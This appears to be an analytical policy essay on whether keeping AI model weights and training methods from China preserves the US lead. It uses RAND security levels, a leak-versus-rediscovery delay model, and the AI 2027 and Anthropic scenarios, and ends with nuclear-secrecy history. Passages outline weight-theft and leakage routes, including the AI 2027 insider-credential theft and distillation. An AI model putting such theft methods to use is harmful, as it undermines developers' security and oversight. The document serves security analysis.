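# Does keeping AI secrets from China preserve the lead of the United States and its allies?

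## What can be kept secret, and what a lead is

Most of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are in the United States and China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the leading American developers, keep their best models on their own servers and sell access to them. Most Chinese developers release their best models as free downloads. American models have stayed some months ahead of Chinese ones, and many American companies and officials argue that the United States can protect this lead by keeping China from obtaining the models and the methods behind them.

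The argument affects how much companies should spend on security, how freely their researchers may talk and travel, and how involved the government should be. Testing it requires knowing what the secrets are, how they reach a rival, and how far ahead the leader would be without them.

### How a developer makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, which is made up of layers of simple, connected processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the model weights are the full set of these numbers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer arrives at them.

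Staff and contractors first gather text, images and code from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process this data for weeks or months, while a training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines the model on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can check, as in mathematics and code. Post-training needs less computing power ("compute") than pre-training but a good deal of human labour. Since early 2025, a growing share of the improvement has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Finally, engineers connect the model to a chat window, web search, filters and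 other software and release it to customers, who see its answers but not its weights. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

### What a rival might want

All of that spending produces one file, the model's weights. For a frontier model the file takes up terabytes, and whoever has a copy can run the model without repeating any of the training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, lists only two other things a thief needs. One is the chips to run the model, which RAND then estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The other is the architecture, the layout of the network, which a thief can perhaps work out from the weights. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, so the theft saves a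 lot of money, but only once. The stolen file stays the same while its owner trains a successor. The theft can also get the rival to that level sooner by at most the length of the lead, since the rival would have got there by then anyway.

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method for building or training models that gives more capability for the same compute. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sorts such methods by stage: network designs and data recipes for pre-training, techniques for post-training, and techniques that make a finished model run better or at lower cost. A method's compute multiplier is how many times as much compute a developer would need to get the same result without it. The paper reports that between 2012 and 2023, the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every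 eight months. At that rate, a developer who missed eight months of progress would need twice the compute, and one who missed two years would need eight times as much. This is evidence that methods matter, but it doesn't show how much of today's progress is still secret, because the paper's example methods come from published work.

A thief who takes a model's weights has a working product at once, while one who takes a method has nothing to run but can use it to improve every model he trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made raw language models much more usable. A rival who had obtained it before publication would have improved each later generation of his models, provided he had the compute, data and engineers to make it work. Turning acquired information into a working product, which economists call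 absorption, can take longer than the theft.

Methods range from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code, and their size is a poor guide to their value. The transformer, the network design behind most current frontier models, is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call. A method loses its value when something better replaces it or a rival finds it independently, which can take weeks or years.

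Training data is easy to copy, but much of it was never secret. Developers scrape it from public websites or buy it from vendors who have other customers. A newer and scarcer kind consists of hard problems, worked solutions and marking schemes that vendors commission from professionals. American vendors also sell this material to Chinese developers. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) argues that the government should stop these sales. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) puts six Chinese labs' spending at about $500 million a year. That figure comes from Forbes via an advocacy group that wants to restrict the sales, so it is best taken as an order of magnitude. A problem set probably stays useful until models solve it reliably, and a buyer needs compute and skill in post-training to benefit from it.

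Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain from practice and that documents do not fully convey. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a US government commission on China, gives the example of the machines that print the finest computer chips. A rival with stolen designs would still struggle to build one, and keeping it running takes decades of experience held by teams of engineers. Nobody can yet copy that experience as a file, but Lohn argues that companies which hand their work over to AI agents are recording more and more of what their staff know in a form that an intruder can steal. He offers no measurement of how far this has gone. Tacit knowledge also seems to stay useful for longer than any single method, since someone who has fixed one failing large training run will be useful on the next. Such a person needs an employer with enough chips to practise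 on.

Chips are barely a secret. A rival can't copy a chip like a file, and one that steals a design still needs a factory to make it. It has to buy, make or smuggle chips, and by Lohn's account Chinese companies have smuggled billions of dollars' worth. The advantage a chip gives shrinks over years, as new generations appear. Chips belong on the list because a rival needs them to run stolen weights, apply a stolen method and train on bought data.

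### How know-how gets out

Intruders steal secrets by breaking into networks, and insiders leak them by carrying material out or talking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 kinds of attack, from exploiting unpatched software to spying on screens. The twenty experts they consulted worried most about people, especially employees who say too much at a conference or a party, former employees, and recruits planted by a rival. This is the judgement of a small group and isn't based on a count of incidents. It is plausible, though, because some secrets can be passed on in a sentence, which is much harder to detect than terabytes of data leaving a building.

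Hiring is a legal way to acquire know-how, because researchers who change employers take their years of practice with them, whatever their contracts forbid. Lohn describes Chinese state efforts to bring researchers to China through incentives, as in the Thousand Talents Program, and through pressure, as in Operation Fox Hunt.

Secrets also get out through what developers publish and sell. Developers publish papers, and some release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They also sell their models' answers, which a rival can use to train its own model. This is called distillation, and the leading American companies accuse Chinese labs of doing it. A follower may not need a leak at all, because it can find the secret through its own research. This is called independent rediscovery, and it is often helped by knowing that there is something to find. Once the first "reasoning"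 models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, were on sale, every competitor knew that the approach worked.

Guards, encryption, vetting and access rules are defenses against intrusion and insiders. To counter distillation, a company has to limit or monitor the use of its product, and that use is also its source of revenue. Management decides whether to publish, while restrictions on hiring or on the sale of data depend largely on law. No measure can prevent others from making the same discovery independently.

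### RAND's scale of security

For the routes that security can narrow, RAND's 2024 report supplied a common scale. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that a system can be expected to stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs, roughly one person with a few days and up to $1,000.
- **SL2:** opportunistic professionals, roughly one capable hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000.
- **SL3:** criminal syndicates and insiders, roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a disgruntled employee.
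- **SL4:** the standard operations of leading state services, roughly 100 specialists with a year and up to $10 million.
- **SL5:** the top-priority operations of the most capable states, roughly 1,000 specialists with years and up to $1 billion.

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than SL4. A system at SL4 "can likely" stop most attacks of the kind that level covers, while for SL5 it need only be plausible to claim this. The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for keeping secrets from China, because the most capable states can mount SL4-type attacks more than a hundred times a year.

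In 2024, RAND considered SL5, the top security level, not yet possible to achieve, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company met even SL3. Both assessments are two years old. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first revision of a standard for SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. This suggests that people are working towards SL5, but not that anyone has reached it.

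Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets, and its upper levels are harsher on researchers. At the fourth level, staff must follow strict travel rules and report their relationships. At the fifth, they cannot work remotely or belong to two of the most sensitive projects at once, and they may have to live on site. Most of the experts who wanted such measures did not dispute that they would be burdensome.

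### Which lead, and in which race

A lead is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that the best Chinese models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". A lead of six months covers a wider gap in capability when progress is faster.

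Such figures compare the best models, but a country can lead in those and still trail in adoption, meaning how widely people build on its models. According to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, though downloads do not by themselves bring revenue or use in business. A lead in military use depends on what armed forces and intelligence services have deployed. There, a better model can even help the other side. Lohn warns that American AI now finds software flaws faster than anyone can install the repairs, and an attacker can study a published repair to learn about the flaw it fixes.

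Lohn's testimony also centres on the distinction between the best model and the most widely used one. He argues that the two countries have different goals. American companies pursue capability regardless of cost, hoping to build an AI that can replace much of the workforce and improve itself. China wants its models to be widely used, and offers free ones that are good enough for many purposes, undercut American services and weaken the leverage that the United States would have as the world's supplier. As support, he notes that Beijing blocks American AI services and favours domestic chips even if that means shortages.

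That evidence fits a wish for self-reliance about as well as it fits a race to get China's AI widely used, and Lohn also mentions the fear of dependence. A company short of chips might also give away good-enough models because it cannot yet build better ones. But if Lohn is even partly right, a month of delay at the frontier hurts China less than people in the American debate tend to assume. He calls China's incentives to steal AI technology mixed, and thinks they are growing now that the leading models are useful for hacking.

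### The months that secrecy adds

The size of the lead does not tell anyone what secrecy is worth. By the estimate of 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, so one would expect some American lead even in a world where every method was public. What secrecy contributes is a difference:

*months added by secrecy = the follower's delay with security − the follower's delay without it*

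Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese developer would take nine months to match a new American model under tight security and seven months under loose security. Tight security then adds two months to the lead, and the other seven come from chips, talent, money and whatever loose security still protects.

Both delays are counted from the day the leader arrives, so any time the leader loses is subtracted from the total. If living on site and working in sealed compartments delayed the American model by three months and the Chinese one by four, the lead would grow by one month. It also matters what "without" means. The choice is between the protection that companies have now and something close to SL4 or SL5, since nobody proposes removing protection altogether. That step could add many months or few, regardless of how much the earlier steps added.

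The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, hosts a proposal for a national sprint to SL5 to secure America's strategic position. A Just Security article argues that denying technology to China may gain time but can no longer determine who leads. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that a lead at the frontier is not enough. It proposes giving American developers legal room to cooperate against theft and distillation if they regularly release capable open-weight models.

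## Theory and scenarios: how much time a secret can buy

A follower can get hold of a secret method through a leak or by working it out independently, and whichever happens first is the one that counts. After that, it still has to turn the method into a working model. Its delay behind the leader is therefore roughly:

*follower's delay = the shorter of leak time and rediscovery time + absorption time*

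All of these times run from the day the leader has the method working.

### A worked example

Suppose a new training method will leak after 4 months, a Chinese developer would discover it independently after 12, and absorbing it takes another 3 months either way. With the leak, the Chinese developer is 4 + 3 = 7 months behind. Under perfect security, it has to make the discovery itself and is 12 + 3 = 15 months behind, so preventing the leak adds 8 months to the lead.

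Now suppose the Chinese developer would find the method after 5 months instead of 12. Perfect security would then cost just as much but add only one month to the delay, taking it from 7 months to 8.

China needs the same time to absorb a secret with or without security, so absorption doesn't affect how much time security adds. Perfect security adds the time between when the secret would have leaked and when China would have rediscovered it, or nothing if rediscovery would have come first. Imperfect security can add part of that time. Delaying a leak from 4 months to 10 adds 6 months if rediscovery takes at least 10 months, but only 1 month if it takes 5.

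In both cases the Chinese developer starts seven months behind, so an outside observer would see the same lag. Telling the cases apart requires knowing how long the follower would have taken without the leak, which nobody can observe while the leak continues. Historical cases are useful partly because historians can sometimes date both when the follower succeeded and when it would have succeeded without the leak.

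The formula is crude. A developer that finds a method by itself has already made many of the mistakes involved in absorbing it, so it may need less time for that step. If absorption then takes one month instead of three, perfect security adds six months in the first case, not eight. Leaks and rediscovery also affect each other. If news that the method works cuts rediscovery from 12 months to 8, guarding the details adds only four months. A frontier model also combines many methods. If the follower needs all of them, it must wait for the last one, so one well-kept secret can delay the whole model, but the delay may be very small if the follower can find substitutes.

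### One theft and a standing leak

In the model, it also matters whether a rival gets weights or methods. Suppose a follower gets all its methods from the leader, seven months late, and then draws level by stealing the leader's weights. The leader's next methods still reach it seven months late, so seven months after the theft it is seven months behind again. The gain lasts longer if the follower does useful research of its own with the stolen model.

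In the first example, an ongoing leak of methods keeps the follower 7 months behind instead of 15. This applies to every new method for as long as the leak lasts, so the leader can't regain the longer lead by training another model.

Stolen weights also lose monetary value. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) treats their value as the cost of training such a model oneself, which was falling about fourfold a year as methods and chips improved. At that rate, weights worth $100 million today would be worth $25 million in one year and about $6 million in two. The paper also considers a future in which training compute levels off while the compute that models use to answer grows a hundredfold. Running a stolen model would then cost much more than the thief had saved on training.

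The standing leak is also the harder one to stop. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, estimates that a spy would need to get out only about a kilobyte of text a month to pass on important methods, compared with two terabytes for a model's weights. He calls this a difference of about a million times, though his own figures make it about two billion. He also assumes that around 1,000 employees of a leading American company had broad access to its methods, and that about 0.5 per cent of them, or five people, were passing information to China. He bases that rate on the Manhattan Project. Even if the company cut access to 200 closely watched employees, Dean thinks at least one spy or coerced employee would probably remain. These are forecasts, informed partly by anonymous polls of security professionals, rather than counts of actual spies.

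### Converting methods into compute

People who argue about secrecy often express its value in chips. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor *g* each year, a developer who is *m* months behind on methods needs *g* to the power of *m*/12 times as much compute for the same result. A nine-month advantage is therefore worth about 2.3 times the compute if methods improve 3x a year, and about 3.8 times if they improve 6x a year.

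There is no agreed rate at which AI methods improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several published estimates. One is 3x a year for pre-training, while two that cover the whole process of making a model are 3.5x and 10x. Another is 1.5x a year for the pre-training of small models and 2.5x for frontier ones. The table shows what different rates would imply, including how long the leader's methods would have to stay exclusive to match the roughly 16-fold American advantage in compute.

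| Efficiency gain per year | Compute value of a 9-month advantage | Months of exclusive methods worth 16 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 2.0 times | 36 |
| 3x | 2.3 times | 30 |
| 6x | 3.8 times | 19 |
| 10x | 5.6 times | 14 |

On these figures, nine months of secret methods matter a good deal but less than the difference in chips. The effect can also be expressed in months of lead. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that the shortage of compute alone should put China about 13 months behind. A sixteenfold gap in compute is four doublings, so each doubling would account for a little over three months, assuming all doublings count equally. A follower that lacked nine months of methods would then fall about four months further behind if methods improve 3x a year, and about six months if they improve 6x. The delay is shorter than nine months because progress also comes from using more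 compute, and the follower can still add compute if it can get the chips.

This is probably the most useful conversion available, but it leaves out a lot, and the omissions don't all point the same way.

The efficiency estimates include publicly known methods. If efficiency improves 3x a year and only half of nine months' progress was secret, the secrets are worth 1.5 times the compute instead of 2.3 times. The estimates for small and frontier models suggest that methods are worth more to developers with more chips, and therefore that a leaked method would help a Chinese company less than it helps an American one. Anthropic also argues that better methods multiply compute but can't replace it. For example, a 2.3-fold advantage in methods and a 16-fold advantage in chips combine to give about a 37-fold advantage.

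However, a leak can spare a follower much of the work of finding out what works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments. A rival that knew which experiments had failed could skip them. The same paper cites similar proportions for Chinese companies. This is weak evidence that they haven't been able to skip most of their experiments, although they may be using the compute they save to run other ones.

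The 16-fold figure is a national total that includes chips used to run models for customers. How much compute a particular developer can use depends on how each country divides its supply. A compute multiplier is also meaningless for a method that no amount of compute can replace.

### How long could methods stay exclusive?

That last possibility is central to the best-known argument for secrecy. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that just enlarging the models of the time would soon fail because developers were running out of text to train on. Whoever found a way past this "data wall" would have an advantage that a rival couldn't get by buying more chips. He expected the leading companies to find one within a year or two, and China to steal it.

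More generally, he says that secrets American companies would discover on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, "could easily be worth 10x-100x compute". At his baseline rate of progress, half an order of magnitude (about 3.2x) a year, American methods would have to stay exclusive for two years to be worth 10x and four years to be worth 100x. He expects further gains from techniques that make a trained model more useful, which would shorten these times. But the claim depends on American companies being years ahead in methods, which in the delay model means that rediscovery would take years.

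He expected this because conditions had changed. Until about 2022 developers published almost everything, so many companies naturally had similar models. By 2024 a few companies that had stopped publishing were making most of the progress, and he expected them to pull ahead of everyone else unless their secrets leaked.

American developers have not pulled ahead by years. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that rivalled American ones at reasoning in January 2025, about seven months after Aschenbrenner's essay, and China's lag in late 2026 is around half a year. This is consistent with his forecast, since he predicted a small lead if security stayed poor, and security did not reach the level he wanted. But a six-month lag could result from Chinese developers either rediscovering methods quickly or stealing them quickly, so testing the forecast requires evidence on how they actually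 got their methods.

Aschenbrenner thinks companies could keep these secrets, because only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of a given breakthrough. He points to trading firms, which protect ideas that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. The comparison only partly holds, because an AI company, unlike a trading firm, sells a product that shows rivals what its method can do, and rivals can ask that product millions of questions.

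He also had a reason to put less weight on chips, because he thought China might be able to build larger data centres than the United States, which would leave better methods as the only advantage. So far, the United States has far more compute than China. If that reverses, secrecy will matter more than the table above suggests.

### What a theft of weights might buy

The most detailed account of a theft of model weights is AI 2027, a forecast written as fiction, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and an invented Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute. Chinese spies already pass on OpenBrain's methods constantly. The weights are much harder to steal, and Chinese leaders think they may have only one chance, so they have to decide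 whether to take the current model or wait for a better one.

The attackers wait until February 2027 and steal Agent-2, an unreleased model that triples the pace of OpenBrain's research on methods. They use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers and copy around 4 per cent of the file from each, all in less than two hours. By August, DeepCent is running the model and has trained it further, but is still two months behind and moving at half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". By then the United States has 70 per cent of the world's compute and China has 10 per cent. The gap is more likely to grow than to shrink.

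The theft, together with a spy who keeps reporting until August, cuts China's lag from about six months to two. Four months is a substantial gain when AI is speeding up research, and in the story it frightens the American government into tightening security and continuing the race. But the advantage fades because China lacks chips. In the scenario, Russia shows the limits of theft even more clearly. Its spies regularly steal methods from American companies, but it gets little out of them because it has no large AI project in which to use them.

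The forecasters chose all of these numbers. The numbers show that a particular set of beliefs about theft, chips and research is consistent, but they aren't evidence for those beliefs. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, China again steals Agent-2 while more than six months behind, but this scenario comes from the same group and adds no independent support. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights as of December 2025.

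It matters to the story that Agent-2 is unreleased. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, by Christopher Covino and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that such models are the ones to worry about and calls for government help in protecting them. At the time, experts put China 7 to 10 months behind, but that estimate may not include the months a developer spends testing and using a model before release. If China trails the public models by seven months and an American company has had a better model in-house for three, stealing that model just before its release would gain China up to ten months.

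Releasing a model also lets rivals distill it and shows them what can be done. While the model stays inside the company, rivals have only their own research and whatever leaks. The IAPS argument is therefore stronger than a general argument for guarding weights, because rivals have fewer legal ways to catch up. It is still unclear how long the advantage lasts, since a company that wants revenue has to release the model or something close to it.

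### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios for that year. In the first, the United States tightens controls on chips and stops Chinese companies from training on the answers of American models. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and China doesn't get comparable models until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States does neither, and China is a few months behind but also benefits from faster adoption at home and cheap exports abroad.

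Anthropic has a commercial interest in this, because the policies it asks for would hold back its competitors and protect its product from copying. It says 12 to 24 months "may be possible", and this is better read as an aspiration than as a measurement. The range isn't absurd, since the low end is close to the 13 months that compute alone should give, according to the estimate 80,000 Hours cites. The high end would require the American advantage in chips to grow, methods to stay exclusive for longer, or both.

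The paper relies surprisingly little on secrecy in the ordinary sense, and theft of weights plays almost no part in it. In its account, the lead depends mainly on chips, which China smuggles or rents abroad, and on access to American models, which Chinese companies use as research assistants and as a source of training material. A company could reach SL5, RAND's highest level of security, and still lose its advantage through those two channels. Anthropic even argues that having more chips leads to better methods, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and so discover more. In its words, "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". If this is right, some of the lead that seems to come from secrecy would return by itself after a leak, as long as the leader keeps its chips.

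### When AI speeds up AI research

A stolen model loses value as newer models appear, but one that can do AI research gives the thief something closer to a staff of researchers, who keep producing new methods after the theft. AI 2027 estimates that stealing Agent-1, the model before Agent-2, would have sped up Chinese research by nearly 50 per cent. Aschenbrenner's worst case is the theft of an automated researcher just before AI progress takes off, because China could then start its own take-off despite being far behind.

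In the delay model, the effect of faster research depends on who has the AI. If AI makes research five times as fast in both countries, a Chinese developer that would have needed 12 months to rediscover a method now needs 2.4. Spies and departing employees probably don't become five times as fast, so if the method still takes four months to leak, the developer rediscovers it first and secrecy adds nothing. If only the American company has the AI, rediscovery still takes 12 months, and in that time the company makes as much progress as it would have made in five years without the AI. Whether the follower has an AI researcher of its own therefore matters far more than any single method, so that researcher's weights become the most valuable secret.

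Each month of lead also gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. If the yearly gain from better methods rose from 3x to 9x, a nine-month lead would be equivalent to having about 5.2 times as much compute, up from 2.3 times. A shorter lead could therefore be worth more than a longer one was when progress was slower.

How likely all this is depends on whether faster research feeds on itself. Cunningham and colleagues set out a condition. Efficient methods produce more capable AI, and more capable AI helps to find further methods. Meanwhile, discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out. Suppose that methods become 1 per cent more efficient, while the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stay the same. If the rate of new improvements then rises by more than 1 per cent, progress accelerates by itself. If it rises by less, progress slows down unless someone adds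 people or chips. In the paper's notation, with *A* for the efficiency of methods, *Ȧ* for the rate of improvement and *C* for the capability of AI, the condition is:

*ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1*

Each *ε* is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity changes when the second rises by 1 per cent. The first term measures how much existing methods help or hinder the search for new ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors, that term is well below one, so they need ever more researchers to keep up their growth. The product of the other two terms measures the feedback loop through AI itself.

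Cunningham and colleagues apply this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. So the loop existed in September 2026 but was too weak to sustain acceleration by itself, though they also find signs that it was getting stronger. They describe the calculation as rough. It relies on reported gains in engineers' productivity, and a moderate error in either percentage could close the gap between them.

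Waiting for visible acceleration may be a poor way to check for a take-off. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), also from September, models the same loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above one, each improvement leads to further improvements that add up to more than the original. When it is below one, the effects die away. A developer can cross this threshold before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can also be rapid below it for other reasons, such as more chips. This result comes from a model and doesn't show which side of the threshold any company is on, but it does mean that a lack of visible acceleration today is weak evidence against a take-off.

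Even above the line, chips could limit what a thief gains. Automated researchers need compute to run and more compute for their experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues list both as possible bottlenecks. A Chinese company that stole an AI researcher but had few chips would have highly capable researchers waiting for compute. In the AI 2027 scenario, 300,000 copies of a later model, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human, speed up OpenBrain's progress on methods by only about 50 times, because experiments take so much compute.

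Some methods can also be improved only so far. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic on a chip. If kernels now use half of what the chip can do, no future secret about them can more than double their speed. AI 2027 assumes that research as a whole has a limit too. If ordinary researchers would run into diminishing returns after five to ten years, AI that made research a hundred times as fast would reach that point in 18 to 36 days. A follower could then catch up, because the leader would have stopped advancing. The months of secrecy would matter only if the leader had used them for something lasting, such as better defences or a safer model.

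### Compute, the cost of secrecy, and the Corson Report

The main objection to all these arguments for protection is that chips decide the outcome anyway. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, argued in 2026 that Chinese and American models were approaching parity and that compute had become "the deciding factor". In her view, restrictions only delay China, probably by a few years, and the United States should focus on talent, factories and electricity.

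The two halves of this argument don't fit together well. If Chinese models are near parity while the United States has many times the compute, then compute hasn't mattered much so far, and something else must be making up the difference, perhaps talent, theft, distillation or published research. Her case is stronger as a claim about the future, when the difference in chips may have had longer to take effect. She treats a delay of a few years as disappointing, but it is more than most supporters of secrecy hope for.

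Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, doubts that anyone can hold a lead for long. He notes that the gap in performance between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He is arguing against giving up safety rules to win the race, and the shortness of leads may be enough to support that argument, but it doesn't settle whether secrecy can preserve a lead. A gap in test scores can close because the leading models are near the maximum score, and even a real convergence could be the result of leaks that better security could have stopped.

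Another objection is that secrecy slows the leader. Researchers who can't discuss their work repeat each other's mistakes, and some good ones will prefer to work elsewhere. Aschenbrenner argues that if security slowed American research by 10 per cent, keeping the advantage would still clearly be better than working at full speed and having everything "instantly stolen".

In the delay model, much depends on the word "instantly". At 90 per cent speed, a year's work takes 13.3 months, so the leader arrives 1.3 months late. If the follower's own research continues as before, perfect security still lengthens the lead in the first example, from 7 months to 13.7, but shortens it slightly, from 7 months to 6.7, in the second, where the follower would rediscover the method after 5 months.

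Perfect security adds a fixed amount to the lead, eight months in the first example or one month in the second, but the loss from the 10 per cent slowdown keeps growing. The slowdown takes away 1.3 months for every year's worth of research, so it would use up the eight-month gain after six years' worth of research and the one-month gain after nine months' worth. The 10 per cent is an assumption, but studies of wartime secrecy orders on patents give some idea of the real losses.

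Aschenbrenner is more convincing when he points out that a single company has too little reason to slow down, because it would lose customers to its American competitors while everyone would share the benefit of a longer national lead. That is a good argument for common rules if the benefit is large, but it doesn't establish how large the benefit is.

American scientists had a similar dispute with their government during the Cold War. In 1982 the physicist Dale Corson chaired a National Academy of Sciences panel on whether to restrict scientific communication for national security. Supporters of tighter controls wanted "security through secrecy", and the panel replied in the Corson Report that "security by accomplishment may have more to offer as a general national strategy" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2012). The panel argued that American security depended on vigorous research,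 which openness helped to sustain. President Reagan later cited Corson's work in a directive that appeared to leave fundamental research as unrestricted as possible.

In the delay model, secrecy lengthens the leak time. Accomplishment lengthens the rediscovery time, because the leader reaches each method sooner and a follower working at its own pace takes longer to catch up. Accomplishment is worth little if methods leak at once, and secrecy is worth little if rivals are about to find the methods anyway. The panel was considering government-funded science, much of it in universities that published their results, whereas the leading AI companies already keep most of their methods to themselves. Its argument therefore applies less to whether these companies should publish than to how freely their own researchers can talk to each other.

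## Historical cases: the atomic bomb and the gas centrifuge

Nuclear weapons are the best-documented case of a country trying to keep a technology from its rivals. Historians have enough records from both sides to date most of the steps.

### Physicists censor themselves

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard wanted to keep nuclear research secret years before there was much to hide. In 1933 he conceived of a chain reaction, in which a particle hits an atom and frees two more particles, which hit other atoms. He patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Britain's leading physicists thought the reaction was unworkable and the secrecy was alien to science.

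In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium atoms, a process physicists soon called fission. If each split released more than one neutron, a chain reaction was possible. Szilard, who had moved to New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep work on the subject quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was studying the same problem. By mid-March 1939 the groups in New York and Paris had both found the extra neutrons.

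Nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, which would show whether a chain reaction could sustain itself. Szilard and his friends tried to keep that number secret. They got Columbia to hold back its papers, and two prominent British physicists promised support. Joliot refused, and his group in France published straight away. The group expected someone else to publish first, needed the credit to raise money for research on nuclear power, and didn't believe that papers passed around privately in four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands. A press release had also led them to believe, wrongly, that an American laboratory had already announced the finding.

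The French estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission came out on 22 April 1939. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries soon had official nuclear research. Joliot's group had assumed that others would soon find the number anyway, which was only partly right. Two groups had found the neutrons independently within weeks, and both believed that physicists everywhere were doing similar experiments, but Weart points out that nobody else was. Germany might have needed months longer to get the number by itself.

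Self-censorship worked better a year later, when the war had changed people's minds. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to suppress a measurement of how carbon absorbs neutrons, but gave in when a senior colleague asked too. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new element that could undergo fission. He didn't realize that this element, plutonium, offered the easiest route to a bomb.

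The one serious slip came in June 1940, when two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards plutonium because they hadn't seen its connection to fission. Protests over their paper helped the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee that read papers on fission before journals printed them. Within weeks, journals had stopped printing sensitive American work, without any government involvement.

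The lack of published papers was also a clue. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear physics, concluded that there was a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the bomb in Britain and America, described this in The New York Review of Books in 1995. He wasn't sure the letter would have made a difference by itself, since Stalin also had reports from spies.

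### Germany and the graphite measurement

Fermi's carbon measurement may have been the most valuable of these secrets. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which is rare and hard to make. Fermi's result suggested that graphite would work. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured much higher absorption in German graphite and concluded that it wouldn't work. The Germans turned to heavy water and never had enough of it. Weart writes that publishing the American value might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

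Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, disagree. They simulated Bothe's experiment and found that his figure for the graphite was only about 20 per cent too high. The error came from a wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which Fermi also used. The German graphite itself was the bigger problem. Boron absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million can ruin a reactor, and the best Siemens graphite contained the equivalent of 6.6 parts per million, compared with 1.4 in the graphite that completed Fermi's first reactor.

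Bothe wrongly ruled out boron, but Wilhelm Hanle of Göttingen found it in April 1941, and a German army review of February 1942 took it into account. The army still rejected graphite because it thought German industry couldn't make it purer. Imports of American petroleum coke, the cleanest raw material, had ended in January 1940, and steelmakers needed the coke that Germany had. The Americans had also seriously considered other moderators until they found unusually pure coke from an oil company in Pennsylvania.

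On this account, German physicists discovered what was wrong with their graphite about a year after Fermi's measurement, without any leak, and then lacked the material to act on it. Publishing an American figure in 1940 might still have helped. Bothe would have learned from it that the problem was his sample, not carbon itself, a year or more before the army lost interest. But Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, had already predicted the same value, so publication would have confirmed a German estimate without supplying any pure coke.

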